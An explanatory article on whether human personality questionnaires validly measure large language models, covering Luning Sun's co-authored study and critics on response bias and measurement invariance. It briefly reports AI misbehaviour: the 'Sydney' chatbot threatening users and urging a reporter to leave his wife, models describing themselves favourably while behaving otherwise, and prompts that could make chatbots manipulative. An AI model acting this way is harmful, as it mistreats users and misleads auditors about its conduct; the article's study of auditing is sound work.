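# Luning Sun and the debate over giving human psychological tests to language models

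## Who Luning Sun is and what it takes to validate a test

Luning Sun is a psychometrician at the University of Cambridge and a research associate at the Psychometrics Centre, part of Cambridge Judge Business School. Psychometrics is the science of building and checking tests of psychological attributes, from reasoning ability to mood. In 2023 Sun co-authored two papers on applying psychometrics to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one, he and his colleagues gave human personality questionnaires to language models and concluded that, for some models, the scores pass the checks psychologists require of a test. In the other, he and a second group of colleagues argued for evaluating AI systems with psychometric methods, but warned that those methods were developed for humans and need rethinking before being applied to machines.

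A personality questionnaire assumes that the person answering it has habits, a history and some knowledge of both. A language model can fill in the same questionnaire and get a score on the same scale, but it is unclear what that score measures. Researchers still disagree about this, and the two papers take opposite sides.

### Sun's post and the two papers

Sun came to AI from human psychological testing. His Cambridge Judge Business School staff page, *Luning Sun*, lists his research areas as personality and ability assessment, test development for education and employment, and adaptive testing in clinics, where each question is chosen based on the answers so far. The Psychometrics Centre's *Dr Luning Sun* lists him as Research Director, with a 2014 PhD in psychology from Cambridge. His interest in the validity of personality tests dates back to at least 2007, when he interned at a psychiatric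 hospital in Munich and worked on a study of how validly a computer could interpret the results of a clinical personality inventory.

The personality study first appeared as a preprint in July 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Sun is a co-author. Gregory Serapio-García, a colleague at the Psychometrics Centre, is co-first author, and the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind led the team, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025).

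Sun had a more senior role in the other work, an October 2023 paper that sets out a framework for bringing psychometrics into AI evaluation. He is one of its three corresponding authors, who supervised the project together. He also helped conceive the idea and structure, while others wrote the early drafts. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study adopts model to predict how AI will perform* reports that he has since co-authored a study of ADeLe, a method that predicts how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks by profiling its abilities.

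### How a questionnaire produces a score

The personality study measures the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood) and openness to experience. These traits make up the model of personality that researchers cite most. Psychologists identified them by collecting the words people use to describe one another and working out which words tend to go together.

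Each trait is a construct, an attribute that psychologists infer from behaviour because nobody can observe it directly. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, and make no claim about an inner psychological state. Some of the critics' objections are weaker against this definition because it claims less. It still leaves open whether the pattern exists and whether "extraversion" is a good name for it.

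A personality questionnaire consists of items, which are statements that the respondent rates. For example, a respondent might rate "I am talkative" on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). An answer of 4 scores 4 for extraversion. "I am quiet" is a reverse-keyed item, meaning that agreement indicates a low level of the trait, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. If the same respondent answers 2 to "I am quiet", that item also scores 4, and the average over the two items is 4.

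Reverse-keyed items also guard against careless or indiscriminate agreement. Someone who answers 5 to everything scores 5 on "I am talkative" and, after reversal, 1 on "I am quiet", which averages to a neutral 3. Without the reverse-keyed item, the same person would look like an extreme extravert.

Researchers give a model each test item in a prompt that contains a short instruction, the statement, and the meaning of the numbers 1 to 5. They can let the model write its answer, restrict its output to those five numbers, or take the number to which it assigns the highest probability. In the personality study, the researchers gave the model every item separately. St John's College's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* explains that earlier researchers had often entered a whole questionnaire at once, which skewed the results because each answer built on the ones before it.

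The statistics used to validate a test need many respondents who differ from one another. A group of people provides this variation, but a model that always returns its most probable answer gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Serapio-García, Sun and their co-authors varied the answers by using persona prompts, which are short descriptions of a person for the model to answer as. One describes somebody who gardens, travels, takes photographs and bakes pies. They combined 50 descriptions with five wordings of the instruction and five wordings of the answer scale to create 1,250 simulated respondents for each model.

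The alternative is to treat each model as one respondent and compare models with each other. Contreras (2026) did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, putting every item to each of 25 models 30 times and averaging the answers. The two designs produce statistics with the same names but different meanings. Consistency across 1,250 personas is evidence that a model portrays varied people coherently, while consistency across 25 models is evidence that the models themselves differ in a coherent way.

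### Reliability and the effect of length

Reliability is how consistent a test's scores are across items, occasions or versions. If an extraversion test has good test–retest reliability, people who take it in March and again in May should rank in roughly the same order both times. If its items are internally consistent, people who agree that they are talkative should also tend to agree that they enjoy parties.

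The usual index of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a test of $k$ items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ (how much respondents' answers to it spread out) and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total score. If the items have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0. When items rise and fall together, the totals spread out much further than that, the fraction shrinks and alpha approaches 1.

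Suppose ten items each have a variance of 1 and a modest average correlation of 0.3. The total then has a variance of 10, plus 0.3 for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different items, which makes 37. Alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 10/37), or about 0.81. Adding 50 more items of the same quality raises the variance of the total to 60 + 0.3 × 3,540 = 1,122, and alpha to 60/59 × (1 − 60/1,122), or about 0.96.

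The personality study counts 0.70 as acceptable, 0.80 as good and 0.90 as excellent, so the test has moved from good to excellent although its items are no more closely related than before. Some of that gain is real, since random errors cancel out over many items. But a long test's alpha is high partly because of its length, and a high alpha does not show that the items reflect one trait. This matters because the study's main questionnaire, the 300-item IPIP-NEO, has 60 items for each trait. Serapio-García, Sun and their co-authors acknowledged the problem and also computed McDonald's omega, which measures how far the items share a single underlying factor. They chose it because length affects it less.

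### The kinds of validity

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too heavy is reliable, because its readings are consistent even though they are wrong. Validity is how far a test measures what it is said to measure, and psychometricians use several kinds of evidence to argue for it.

Convergent validity is agreement with another test of the same construct. The second questionnaire in the personality study is the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). Respondents who score high for extraversion on the IPIP-NEO should also do so on the BFI.

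A test has discriminant validity if it does not correlate strongly with measures that theory says it shouldn't. IPIP-NEO extraversion should correlate more strongly with BFI extraversion than with BFI agreeableness or BFI neuroticism. If some respondents described themselves favorably on every trait and others unfavorably, every pair of desirable traits would correlate highly. The two extraversion scales would then agree very well without measuring anything specific to extraversion, and checking convergence alone would not reveal the problem.

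A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with something outside the test that theory links to the construct. For example, agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, so agreeableness scores should fall as a measure of aggression rises. But if that measure is another questionnaire filled in by the same respondent, the correlation may show only that the respondent uses words consistently. A language model could do this because it has learned from text in which "agreeable" and "aggressive" seldom describe the same person.

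Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts behaviour or a later outcome. It is the kind of validity closest to what users of a test want to know. An employer, for example, asks whether an aptitude score predicts job performance. For a chatbot, one might ask whether its agreeableness score predicts how it treats an angry customer.

A test can be very reliable without being valid. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. From 25 models' answers he derived five scales, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. He then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary user prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same five qualities, and three language models rated all of them. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings (95%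 confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

Noisy ratings do not explain these weak correlations. Unreliable measures limit how high a correlation can go, but Contreras estimated that limit at between 0.55 and 0.78 for his five scales, far above what he found. The human raters and the model judges also agreed with each other at 0.51, so the replies differed in ways that both could detect. Only verbosity came close to tracking behaviour, with a correlation of 0.40, and with 25 models even that confidence interval includes zero. Because the items did not come from human tests, the result is little evidence about the Big Five in particular. It does show that a scale can have an excellent alpha and almost no predictive validity, and that writing items about AI behaviour does not fix this by itself.

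Comparing a model with people also requires measurement invariance, which means the test relates to its construct in the same way in both groups. Without it, equal scores may mean different things.

### What is at stake

In 2023 journalists published conversations with "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users and urged one reporter to leave his wife. A developer would want to know about such tendencies before release. St John's College reports that the team behind the personality study has made its data and code public and argues that the tool could help audit advanced models before they reach users. The team also found that prompts can shift the personality a model displays, and worries that people could use this to make chatbots more persuasive and manipulative. In the team's view, regulators need a validated measure because they can't enforce a rule about a quality that nobody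 can measure.

An audit with a bad test may be worse than none, because it can give false reassurance or raise a false alarm. Serapio-García himself has described how a chatbot can answer a questionnaire as though it were very agreeable and then behave aggressively in a real task. In Contreras's data, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored about two standard deviations below the average model for guardedness on a self-report questionnaire, but human raters who read its replies judged it slightly more guarded than average. An auditor who had only the questionnaire would have judged the model incautious.

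Both camps therefore want validation, but they disagree about what it can achieve when the test was written for people. Serapio-García, Sun and their co-authors hold that a human questionnaire can be validated for a language model, at least for larger, instruction-tuned models (those with further training in following instructions) and under particular prompts. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, hold that human personality tests do not transfer to models, because models' answers do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality, among them stability over time and consistency across situations. Another option, which the framework paper Sun helped to supervise suggests and *Position* (2025) urges more bluntly, is to use psychometricians' methods for building and checking tests to make new tests for AI.

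## The case for: a human questionnaire checked on 18 models

The main evidence that a human questionnaire can work on a language model comes from the personality study that Sun co-authored. The published article, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits this claim to some models under specific prompts. The preprint, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), reports tests of 18 models from five families: Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT. Six are base models, which only continue text, and 12 are instruction-tuned.

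All 18 models are now out of date. The newest is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the team added in a later revision. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and although the method still applies to them, their results may differ.

### How the models took the tests

Each model answered 419 items, 344 of them from the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. The other 75 come from four questionnaires on related matters and make up 11 scales: two for mood (positive and negative), four for aspects of aggression, three for values (achievement, conformity and security) and two for how creative a person feels.

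The BFI grew out of research on the adjectives people use to describe one another, while the IPIP-NEO describes more concrete preferences, such as liking variety more than routine. The team expected adjectives to be easier for a language model, so it considered the IPIP-NEO the harder test.

Each prompt contained the persona description, a lead-in such as "Thinking about the statement", the item, and the answer scale, in that order. The team used the same 1,250 simulated respondents for every questionnaire, so it could link each respondent's scores across questionnaires.

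The model received each item separately, so it could not use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. Any consistency had to come from the description and from how the model interpreted the item.

For the PaLM models, the researchers read the probabilities of the permitted answers directly and chose the most likely answer. They did not have the same access to every other model, so for the rest they used software that restricts the output to the permitted numbers and returns the most likely one.

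The descriptions come from PersonaChat, a set of 1,155 fictional profiles that crowdworkers wrote. Most are about jobs, food and hobbies, but a few state a personality trait directly. One person is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family, and another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out. Two of the 50 describe the same widowed photographer in nearly the same words. The 1,250 respondents are in effect about 50 people, each questioned in 25 slightly different ways, so significance tests that count them as 1,250 independent cases overstate the evidence. Serapio-García and colleagues judged this variation unsuitable for a conventional factor analysis and ran one only as an exploration.

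### The pass marks

For reliability, a scale had to reach 0.70 on each of Cronbach's alpha, McDonald's omega and Guttman's lambda-6, the last of which reflects how well the other items predict each item. For convergent validity, the matching scales of the two personality questionnaires had to correlate at 0.60 or more on average.

The discriminant check uses the gap between two kinds of correlation:

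$$\Delta = r_{\text{conv}} - \bar{r}_{\text{disc}}$$

Here $r_{\text{conv}}$ is the correlation between the two scales for the same trait, and $\bar{r}_{\text{disc}}$ is the average absolute correlation with the other traits. To pass, a model needed a gap of at least 0.40 between them. Suppose a model's two extraversion scales correlate at 0.85. If extraversion correlates with the other traits at 0.35 on average, the gap is 0.50 and the model passes. If that average is 0.60, the gap is 0.25 and the model fails, even though its two extraversion scales still correlate at 0.85.

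For criterion validity, the correlations with mood, aggression, values and creativity had to be in the same direction as those found in people and at least as strong. The team counted a trait as validly measured in a model only if it passed every check. The correlation cut-offs come from a statistics textbook that labels 0.40 moderate and 0.60 strong, so a model at 0.39 hardly differs from one at 0.41.

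### Which models passed

Eight of the 18 models show the pattern. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

| Model | Type | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Convergent correlation | Discriminant correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
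| Llama 2 70B | base | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | tuned | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | tuned | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | tuned | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

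The base models failed. In all three sizes of Llama 2, a respondent's extraversion score on one questionnaire was essentially unrelated to their extraversion score on the other. Tuning mattered more than size, since the tuned Flan-PaLM 8B did far better than the base PaLM 62B, which is almost eight times as large. Within a family of tuned models, the larger ones generally did better.

The results for PaLM 62B show why the team wanted more than one index of reliability. Its omega was above 0.99 for every trait, which suggests near-perfect reliability, but its alpha was negative for two traits. The researchers suspect that the model misread some items or gave them the same extreme answer whatever the persona. A model that repeated one number for every item would also have a high omega and a negative alpha, because the reverse-keyed items, once scored, would run opposite to the rest.

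Seven of the 12 tuned models reached the discriminant mark, but the preprint is inconsistent on two of them. Its summary table gives Llama 2-Chat 70B a gap of 0.39 and GPT-4o mini a gap of 0.38, both just short of the mark, while its detailed table gives 0.42 and 0.43. The higher figures are probably right, because they match the difference between the correlations reported for each model. Each lower figure is identical to that model's discriminant correlation, so someone may have copied the wrong column.

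GPT-3.5 Turbo failed even though its reliability was good to excellent and its convergent correlation of 0.84 was well above the threshold. Its scores for different traits also correlated with each other, at 0.55 on average. Much of the agreement between the two questionnaires therefore came from something common to several traits, perhaps how favourably a persona described itself.

Some of this remains in the models that passed. The correlation between different traits still averages 0.42 in GPT-4o, whereas the team notes that the Big Five are only weakly related in people. A gap of 0.48 shows that the model's answers distinguish extraversion from agreeableness, but not that they separate the two as much as people's answers do.

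Conscientious people tend to value achievement, conformity and security. In the criterion check, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated with those three values at 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59, results typical of the better models. Model size was a less reliable guide to performance on this check, as the smallest Llama 2-Chat did better than the larger versions on the link between conscientiousness and achievement.

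Because the criteria are questionnaires too, these correlations may show only that the models use words consistently. Serapio-García and colleagues come close to saying this when they observe that reliability and validity rose along with reading comprehension, question answering and reasoning, and suggest that the abilities behind instruction following also help a model emulate personality. On that account, the base models may have failed because they could not keep to a role, and the statistics partly measure skill at role-playing. A study of a values questionnaire, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), fits this reading, since models answered less consistently when there were fewer explicit cues to the value each item was about.

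### Setting a trait with adjectives

In a second set of experiments, the team tried to change the models' scores. It started with adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had tied to the Big Five, and a psychometrician filled the gaps. The final list had 104 adjectives in pairs of opposites, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion or "stingy" and "generous" for agreeableness.

Qualifiers turned each pair of adjectives into nine levels. For example, level 1 is "extremely silent", level 4 "a bit silent", level 5 "neither silent nor talkative" and level 9 "extremely talkative". Each prompt combined several adjectives for one trait at one level with one of the 50 descriptions. Five traits at nine levels gave 45 profiles, and pairing each with all 50 descriptions gave 2,250 prompts. The model then filled in the IPIP-NEO.

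The scores followed the instructions closely. In 11 of the 12 tuned models, the rank correlation between the prompted level and the resulting score averaged at least 0.80 across the traits. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest on a five-point scale. But a high rank correlation can occur with a small effect. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores followed roughly the right order, but its medians moved by only 0.78 points on average.

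Models did worse when prompted on all five traits at once. The team tested all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low levels. GPT-4o's average shift fell from about 3.5 points to 2.5. Llama 2-Chat 13B had a median neuroticism score of 3.79 when prompted for extremely low neuroticism and 4.42 when prompted for extremely high. It evidently could not combine calmness with other extreme traits, such as disagreeableness.

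Shaping is a useful check on the questionnaire. If a prompt describes someone as extremely talkative and the extraversion score does not rise, something is wrong with the test or with the model's understanding of it. But any model that understands the adjectives should pass this check, since the items describe much the same traits in other words.

### The social media test

All of these results come from questionnaires. Two measures may agree because they share a format, a problem psychologists call common method bias. To avoid it, Sun and Serapio-García designed a test of behaviour and ran it with Mustafa Safdari, the other co-first author.

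They used four models: Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. They gave each model the same 2,250 shaping prompts, but replaced the questionnaire item with a request for Facebook status updates on topics such as work, family and romance. The target was 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM and 1.125 million from each of the others. Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that predicts personality from text, then rated the updates. Its developers had trained it on real status updates that were never public, so the models could not have been trained on the same data.

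The questionnaire scores and the ratings of the posts correlated at 0.67 on average. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.38 for the same comparison in people, and all four models exceeded that. The team concluded that the questionnaire captures underlying levels of personality that also show in a model's behavior.

The design cannot support that conclusion, because the same adjectives drive both measurements. A model told to be "extremely talkative" will agree on the questionnaire that it is talkative, and will also write posts like a talkative person. The two results will therefore correlate whether or not the model has any trait of its own. The request for posts even required each update to "reflect the person's character and description".

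The prompt alone could produce a correlation between questionnaire scores and posts of roughly the size the team found, with no standing trait behind it. Averaged over the five traits, the prompted level correlated with GPT-4o's questionnaire scores at 0.97 and with the ratings of its posts at 0.82. If the prompt were the only link between scores and posts, the two would correlate at about 0.97 × 0.82, or 0.8. For Flan-PaLM 540B the product is 0.96 × 0.68, or about 0.65. This calculation is approximate. It uses the prompts that target the trait in question, so if the 0.67 also covers prompts aimed at the other four traits, the prompted level would account for less of it.

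The comparison with people is also less impressive than it looks, because the shaping prompts pushed the models to both ends of every scale, and correlations grow when scores are more spread out. The human participants filled in a questionnaire and posted online without being given similar instructions, such as to be extremely anxious.

Serapio-García and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They chose status updates because they thought a model would be less likely to copy the adjectives into free writing and would draw on deeper associations instead. But their own examples suggest that copying still happened. "Depressed" and "nervous", both on the list of adjectives for neuroticism, are among the most frequent words in Flan-PaLM's posts for high levels of that trait. One of its posts for high openness calls the writer "spontaneous", which is on the list for openness. Another set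 of posts repeats, almost line by line, a persona's description of being 32, living with parents and playing video games all day.

Researchers could test how much of the correlation remains by taking only the 50 personas whose prompts say "extremely talkative" and checking whether those with higher extraversion scores also write more extraverted posts. The adjectives are the same for all 50, so they can't create the correlation. The persona descriptions still could, so a stricter test would also drop the personas and compare different models under a neutral prompt. The first check should be easy to run with the team's public data.

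Later work gives some reason to doubt that researchers would find a lasting trait in a model. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues found that persona prompts made the self-reports of 11 newer models steadier across conversations, but did not make the models' behaviour match those reports. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues could usually tell from a model's questionnaire answers that it had a trait persona, but mostly not from its behaviour in other tasks. If models had traits of their own, one would also expect them to differ from each other. In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores.

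The social media test still has some value because it shows that four models could express a description from a rating scale in free writing, clearly enough for an independent tool to detect it. A developer who gives a chatbot a persona might reasonably use a questionnaire to check that the model has understood it. The answers would not show whether the chatbot follows that persona when dealing with a difficult customer.

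### How far the claim reaches

The team consistently calls what it measures "synthetic" personality. The word fits the design because the validity figures rest on personas and do not establish that GPT-4o is agreeable or anxious without one.

The researchers concede other limits. They gave every test in English, to models trained mostly on text from Western Europe and North America. They examined behaviour only in response to a single request, not over a conversation in which a persona might slip. They also scored fixed answer options, and acknowledge that letting the model write freely might give a more realistic picture of its behaviour. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work and employed five of the nine authors, though not Sun.

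In places, the preprint goes beyond its evidence. Its discussion describes the method as an auditing tool that can "proactively predict toxic behavioral patterns" across many tasks, but no experiment in the study tested that. The closest experiment had models write status updates just after reading a prompt that described them as extremely unkind and extremely selfish, and those updates contained more swearing.

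## The case against: response bias, prompt sensitivity and measurement invariance

In November 2023, four months after the personality preprint appeared, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues released *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They also reported acceptable reliability figures from language models, but concluded that the tests did not work. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into five traits as people's answers do.

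### Agreeing with opposite statements

Agree bias is a tendency to agree with items whatever they say. To measure it, Sühr and colleagues reverse the answers to reverse-keyed items, as a scorer would, and then subtract the average for those items from the average for the rest:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} s_i^c(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} s_i^c(x)$$

Here $T$ is the set of ordinary items, $F$ is the set of reverse-keyed items, and $s_i^c(x)$ is respondent $i$'s score on item $x$ after any reversal. Suppose a model answers 4 to both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet". Reversal turns the second answer into a 2, so the extraversion score is 3, the midpoint of the scale, but the bias is 4 − 2 = 2. A respondent who answers 5 to everything has the maximum bias of 4.

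Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to three models without personas and compared them with 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. The average response bias was close to zero in people, 0.6 in GPT-4, and 1.5 in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A bias of 1.5 is very rare in people (p < 0.005). GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. These are 2023 models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

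The problem has not gone away, however. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 instruction-tuned models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They used the IPIP-NEO, as the personality study did, but gave the models no personas and treated each model as one respondent. They describe an answer as

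$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ is their bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. A high trait level therefore raises the raw answers to ordinary items and lowers the raw answers to reverse-keyed items, while a bias moves both in the same direction.

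If respondents differ mainly in their traits, their average raw answers to the two kinds of item should correlate negatively, whereas differences mainly in bias should produce a positive correlation. The correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits for 20,993 people, and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models.

The share of variation due to bias is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is that correlation. For neuroticism, the models' correlation of 0.68 gives a share of 84%, and the human correlation of −0.82 gives 9%. Across all five traits, the share was 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people.

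These percentages describe differences between models, not the error in any one model's score. If models have nearly the same trait levels, even a small bias will account for most of the differences between them. The ten proprietary models in the sample were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as biased on openness and extraversion. The open-weight models were generally more biased, and the larger ones were only slightly less biased than the smaller ones.

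Sühr and colleagues suspected that agree bias comes from training on human feedback, because people may prefer models that agree with them. Meyer and colleagues' results don't fit that explanation well. Training that rewards agreement should push all models towards agreement, but some of the models they tested leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement.

Response bias can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 personality and risk-taking measures and found that the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less the models' answers to different items correlated (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on measures with few or no reverse-keyed items but negative on balanced measures, falling to −0.52 on one behavioural task. A high alpha on a one-sided questionnaire may therefore show only that some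 models agree more readily than others.

The design of the personality study answers this objection well. Between 40% and 60% of the IPIP-NEO items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so an agree bias that differed between personas would largely cancel out instead of raising alpha. GPT-4o's alpha of 0.97 on the 60 extraversion items implies an average correlation of about 0.35 between items after reverse-scoring, which agree bias could not produce on a nearly balanced scale.

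But the answer covers only differences between personas. If a model agreed too readily under every persona, each item's scores would shift by a constant, which would not change the correlations that all the study's reliability and validity checks rely on. Such a model could still pass them. The shift would have little effect on IPIP-NEO averages, but it could distort scores on a questionnaire with few reverse-keyed items.

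### Answers that look good

Reverse-keyed items do not protect against social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A respondent who answers 5 to "I am kind" and 1 to "I am rude" has an agree bias of zero and a perfect score for agreeableness, whether or not those answers are accurate. Meyer and colleagues point out that their method would count this bias as part of the trait.

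Training seems to move scores in the desirable direction. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found a systematic shift towards socially desirable traits. In the personality study, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral likewise scored higher than the base versions on every trait except neuroticism, on which they scored lower. Flan-PaLM's scores also changed with model size. On the BFI, its median agreeableness rose from 3.33 in the smallest version to 3.89 in the largest, while its median neuroticism fell from 2.75 to 2.38. Its scores on the IPIP-NEO changed less.

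Some of this may be genuine, since developers train chatbots to be helpful and polite. A questionnaire alone cannot distinguish a model that behaves more agreeably from one that only describes itself that way. The personality study's discriminant check would detect a favourable slant that differed between personas, but not one shared by all of them.

### Changing the prompt

A model's score is hard to interpret if a small change in the prompt alters it. The framework paper that Sun helped to supervise distinguishes prompts that add random error from prompts that shift scores systematically. Averaging over many wordings can reduce random error, but it does not help if every wording shifts the score in the same direction.

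Serapio-García and colleagues deliberately varied the wording of their prompts. They used five lead-ins, including "Considering the statement" and "Regarding the statement", and five requests for a rating, including "rate how much you agree" and "rate your level of agreement". The better models' scores remained reliable across these variations, but the wordings are close synonyms. The listed answer scales also all run from disagreement to agreement, so the study does not show what happens when the order is reversed.

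The team gave each simulated respondent matching wordings across questionnaires, which could also inflate the evidence for convergent validity. If one wording made a model describe itself more favourably on both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, that shared shift would increase the correlation between them. Researchers could check how much this matters by comparing a single persona's scores across the 25 combinations of wording.

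Meyer and colleagues tried larger changes. They reversed the answer scale, showed or hid earlier items, and either let the model generate an answer or read the probabilities it assigned to the options. In all ten conditions, models' answers were still much less consistent on measures with more reverse-keyed items (correlations from −0.83 to −0.95).

Meyer and colleagues also scored models on ordinary items alone and then on reverse-keyed items alone, and often got different profiles. Their index of this instability averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Choosing items selectively could therefore change the personality a model appears to have.

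Asking each item separately, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, removes order effects. It also avoids one very long prompt, in which models can give too much weight to the beginning or end. Results from Sühr and colleagues suggest that the precaution is worthwhile. Llama 2's average alpha was 0.94 with its earlier answers in the prompt and 0.85 without them. The difference was only 0.02 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

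Asking items separately solves a measurement problem, but it does not resemble ordinary use. People talk to chatbots over many turns, and each reply depends on what came before. A questionnaire that starts a new conversation for every item would give the same score to a chatbot that stays friendly throughout a long argument and one that becomes hostile halfway through.

The personality study also cannot show whether scores would stay the same in translation, because it used only English. Related research on the effect of language is disputed. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025) re-examines a study that had found different cultural tendencies when models answered in two languages. With more models and more test items, the language of the prompt had minimal effect. This result is reassuring about translation, but the paper attributes the original finding to the particular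 models and tasks used, which is not reassuring about the tests. The paper also concerns cultural tendencies rather than the Big Five.

### Whether the items measure the same traits

Sühr and colleagues express measurement invariance, which any comparison between a model's score and a person's requires, as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where $x$ is a set of answers, $w$ is the respondent's trait level, $v$ is the group the respondent belongs to, and $F$ is the distribution of answers. In other words, once we know how extraverted a respondent is, learning whether it is a person or a model should tell us nothing more about how it will answer. If a model and an equally extraverted person have different chances of agreeing with "I like parties", the test is not invariant.

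Psychologists usually check this with factor analysis, which looks for items that vary together. In its simplest form,

$$x = \lambda w + \varepsilon$$

where $\lambda$ is the factor loading, the strength of the link between an item and a trait, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the answer. With standardised scores, a loading of 0.7 on a single trait means that the item correlates with the trait at 0.7. "I feel comfortable around people" should have a high loading on extraversion and loadings near zero on the other four traits. Invariance requires the loadings to be the same in both groups.

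Sühr and colleagues tested this with the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, and personas taken from the personality preprint. They collected 100 completed questionnaires from each model in each setting. No model produced the five distinct groups of items that appear in human data. GPT-4 partly separated ordinary items from reverse-keyed ones, but the other two models did not.

They then used several indices to measure how well the expected structure fitted the answers. One is the comparative fit index, for which they count 0.95 or more as acceptable. The table gives the results for personas when the models answered each item separately.

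| Respondents | Alpha | Fit: one factor per trait | Fit: three parts per trait | Fit: all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

GPT-4's alpha was slightly higher than people's, even though its answers did not fit the five-trait structure. Sühr and colleagues conclude that neither alpha nor omega meaningfully measures reliability when the factor model does not fit.

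The human data missed the 0.95 mark too. With one factor per trait, GPT-4 was almost as close to it as people were. The difference appeared when the researchers divided each trait into three parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. This improved the fit for people from 0.79 to 0.90 but reduced GPT-4's from 0.74 to 0.50. (The human figure for all five traits together comes from a different questionnaire, so that comparison is looser.)

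Adding a factor for agree bias brought the fit for the human data to acceptable or nearly acceptable levels, but the calculation did not reach a solution for any language model. That failure is weaker evidence, because 100 respondents are few for such a complex analysis. Sühr and colleagues did not run the formal test of equal loadings, which makes sense only if the factor structure already fits each group. Their evidence against invariance is that the structure did not fit the language models' data.

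Serapio-García and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on factor analysis. They were using established scales, not building new ones. Their personas were repeated with small changes in wording, and so varied less randomly than separate people would. The researchers also scored each trait as a simple average, so they saw no need to check the factor structure if the scores passed the other tests.

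The point about personas is sound, though it counts equally against the correlations the team did rely on. The other two reasons are less convincing. A scale's structure is established only in the populations where researchers have tested it, and language models are a new population. An average score can still predict something useful without a clear factor structure, but that does not justify reading a model's 4.2 for extraversion as if it were a person's.

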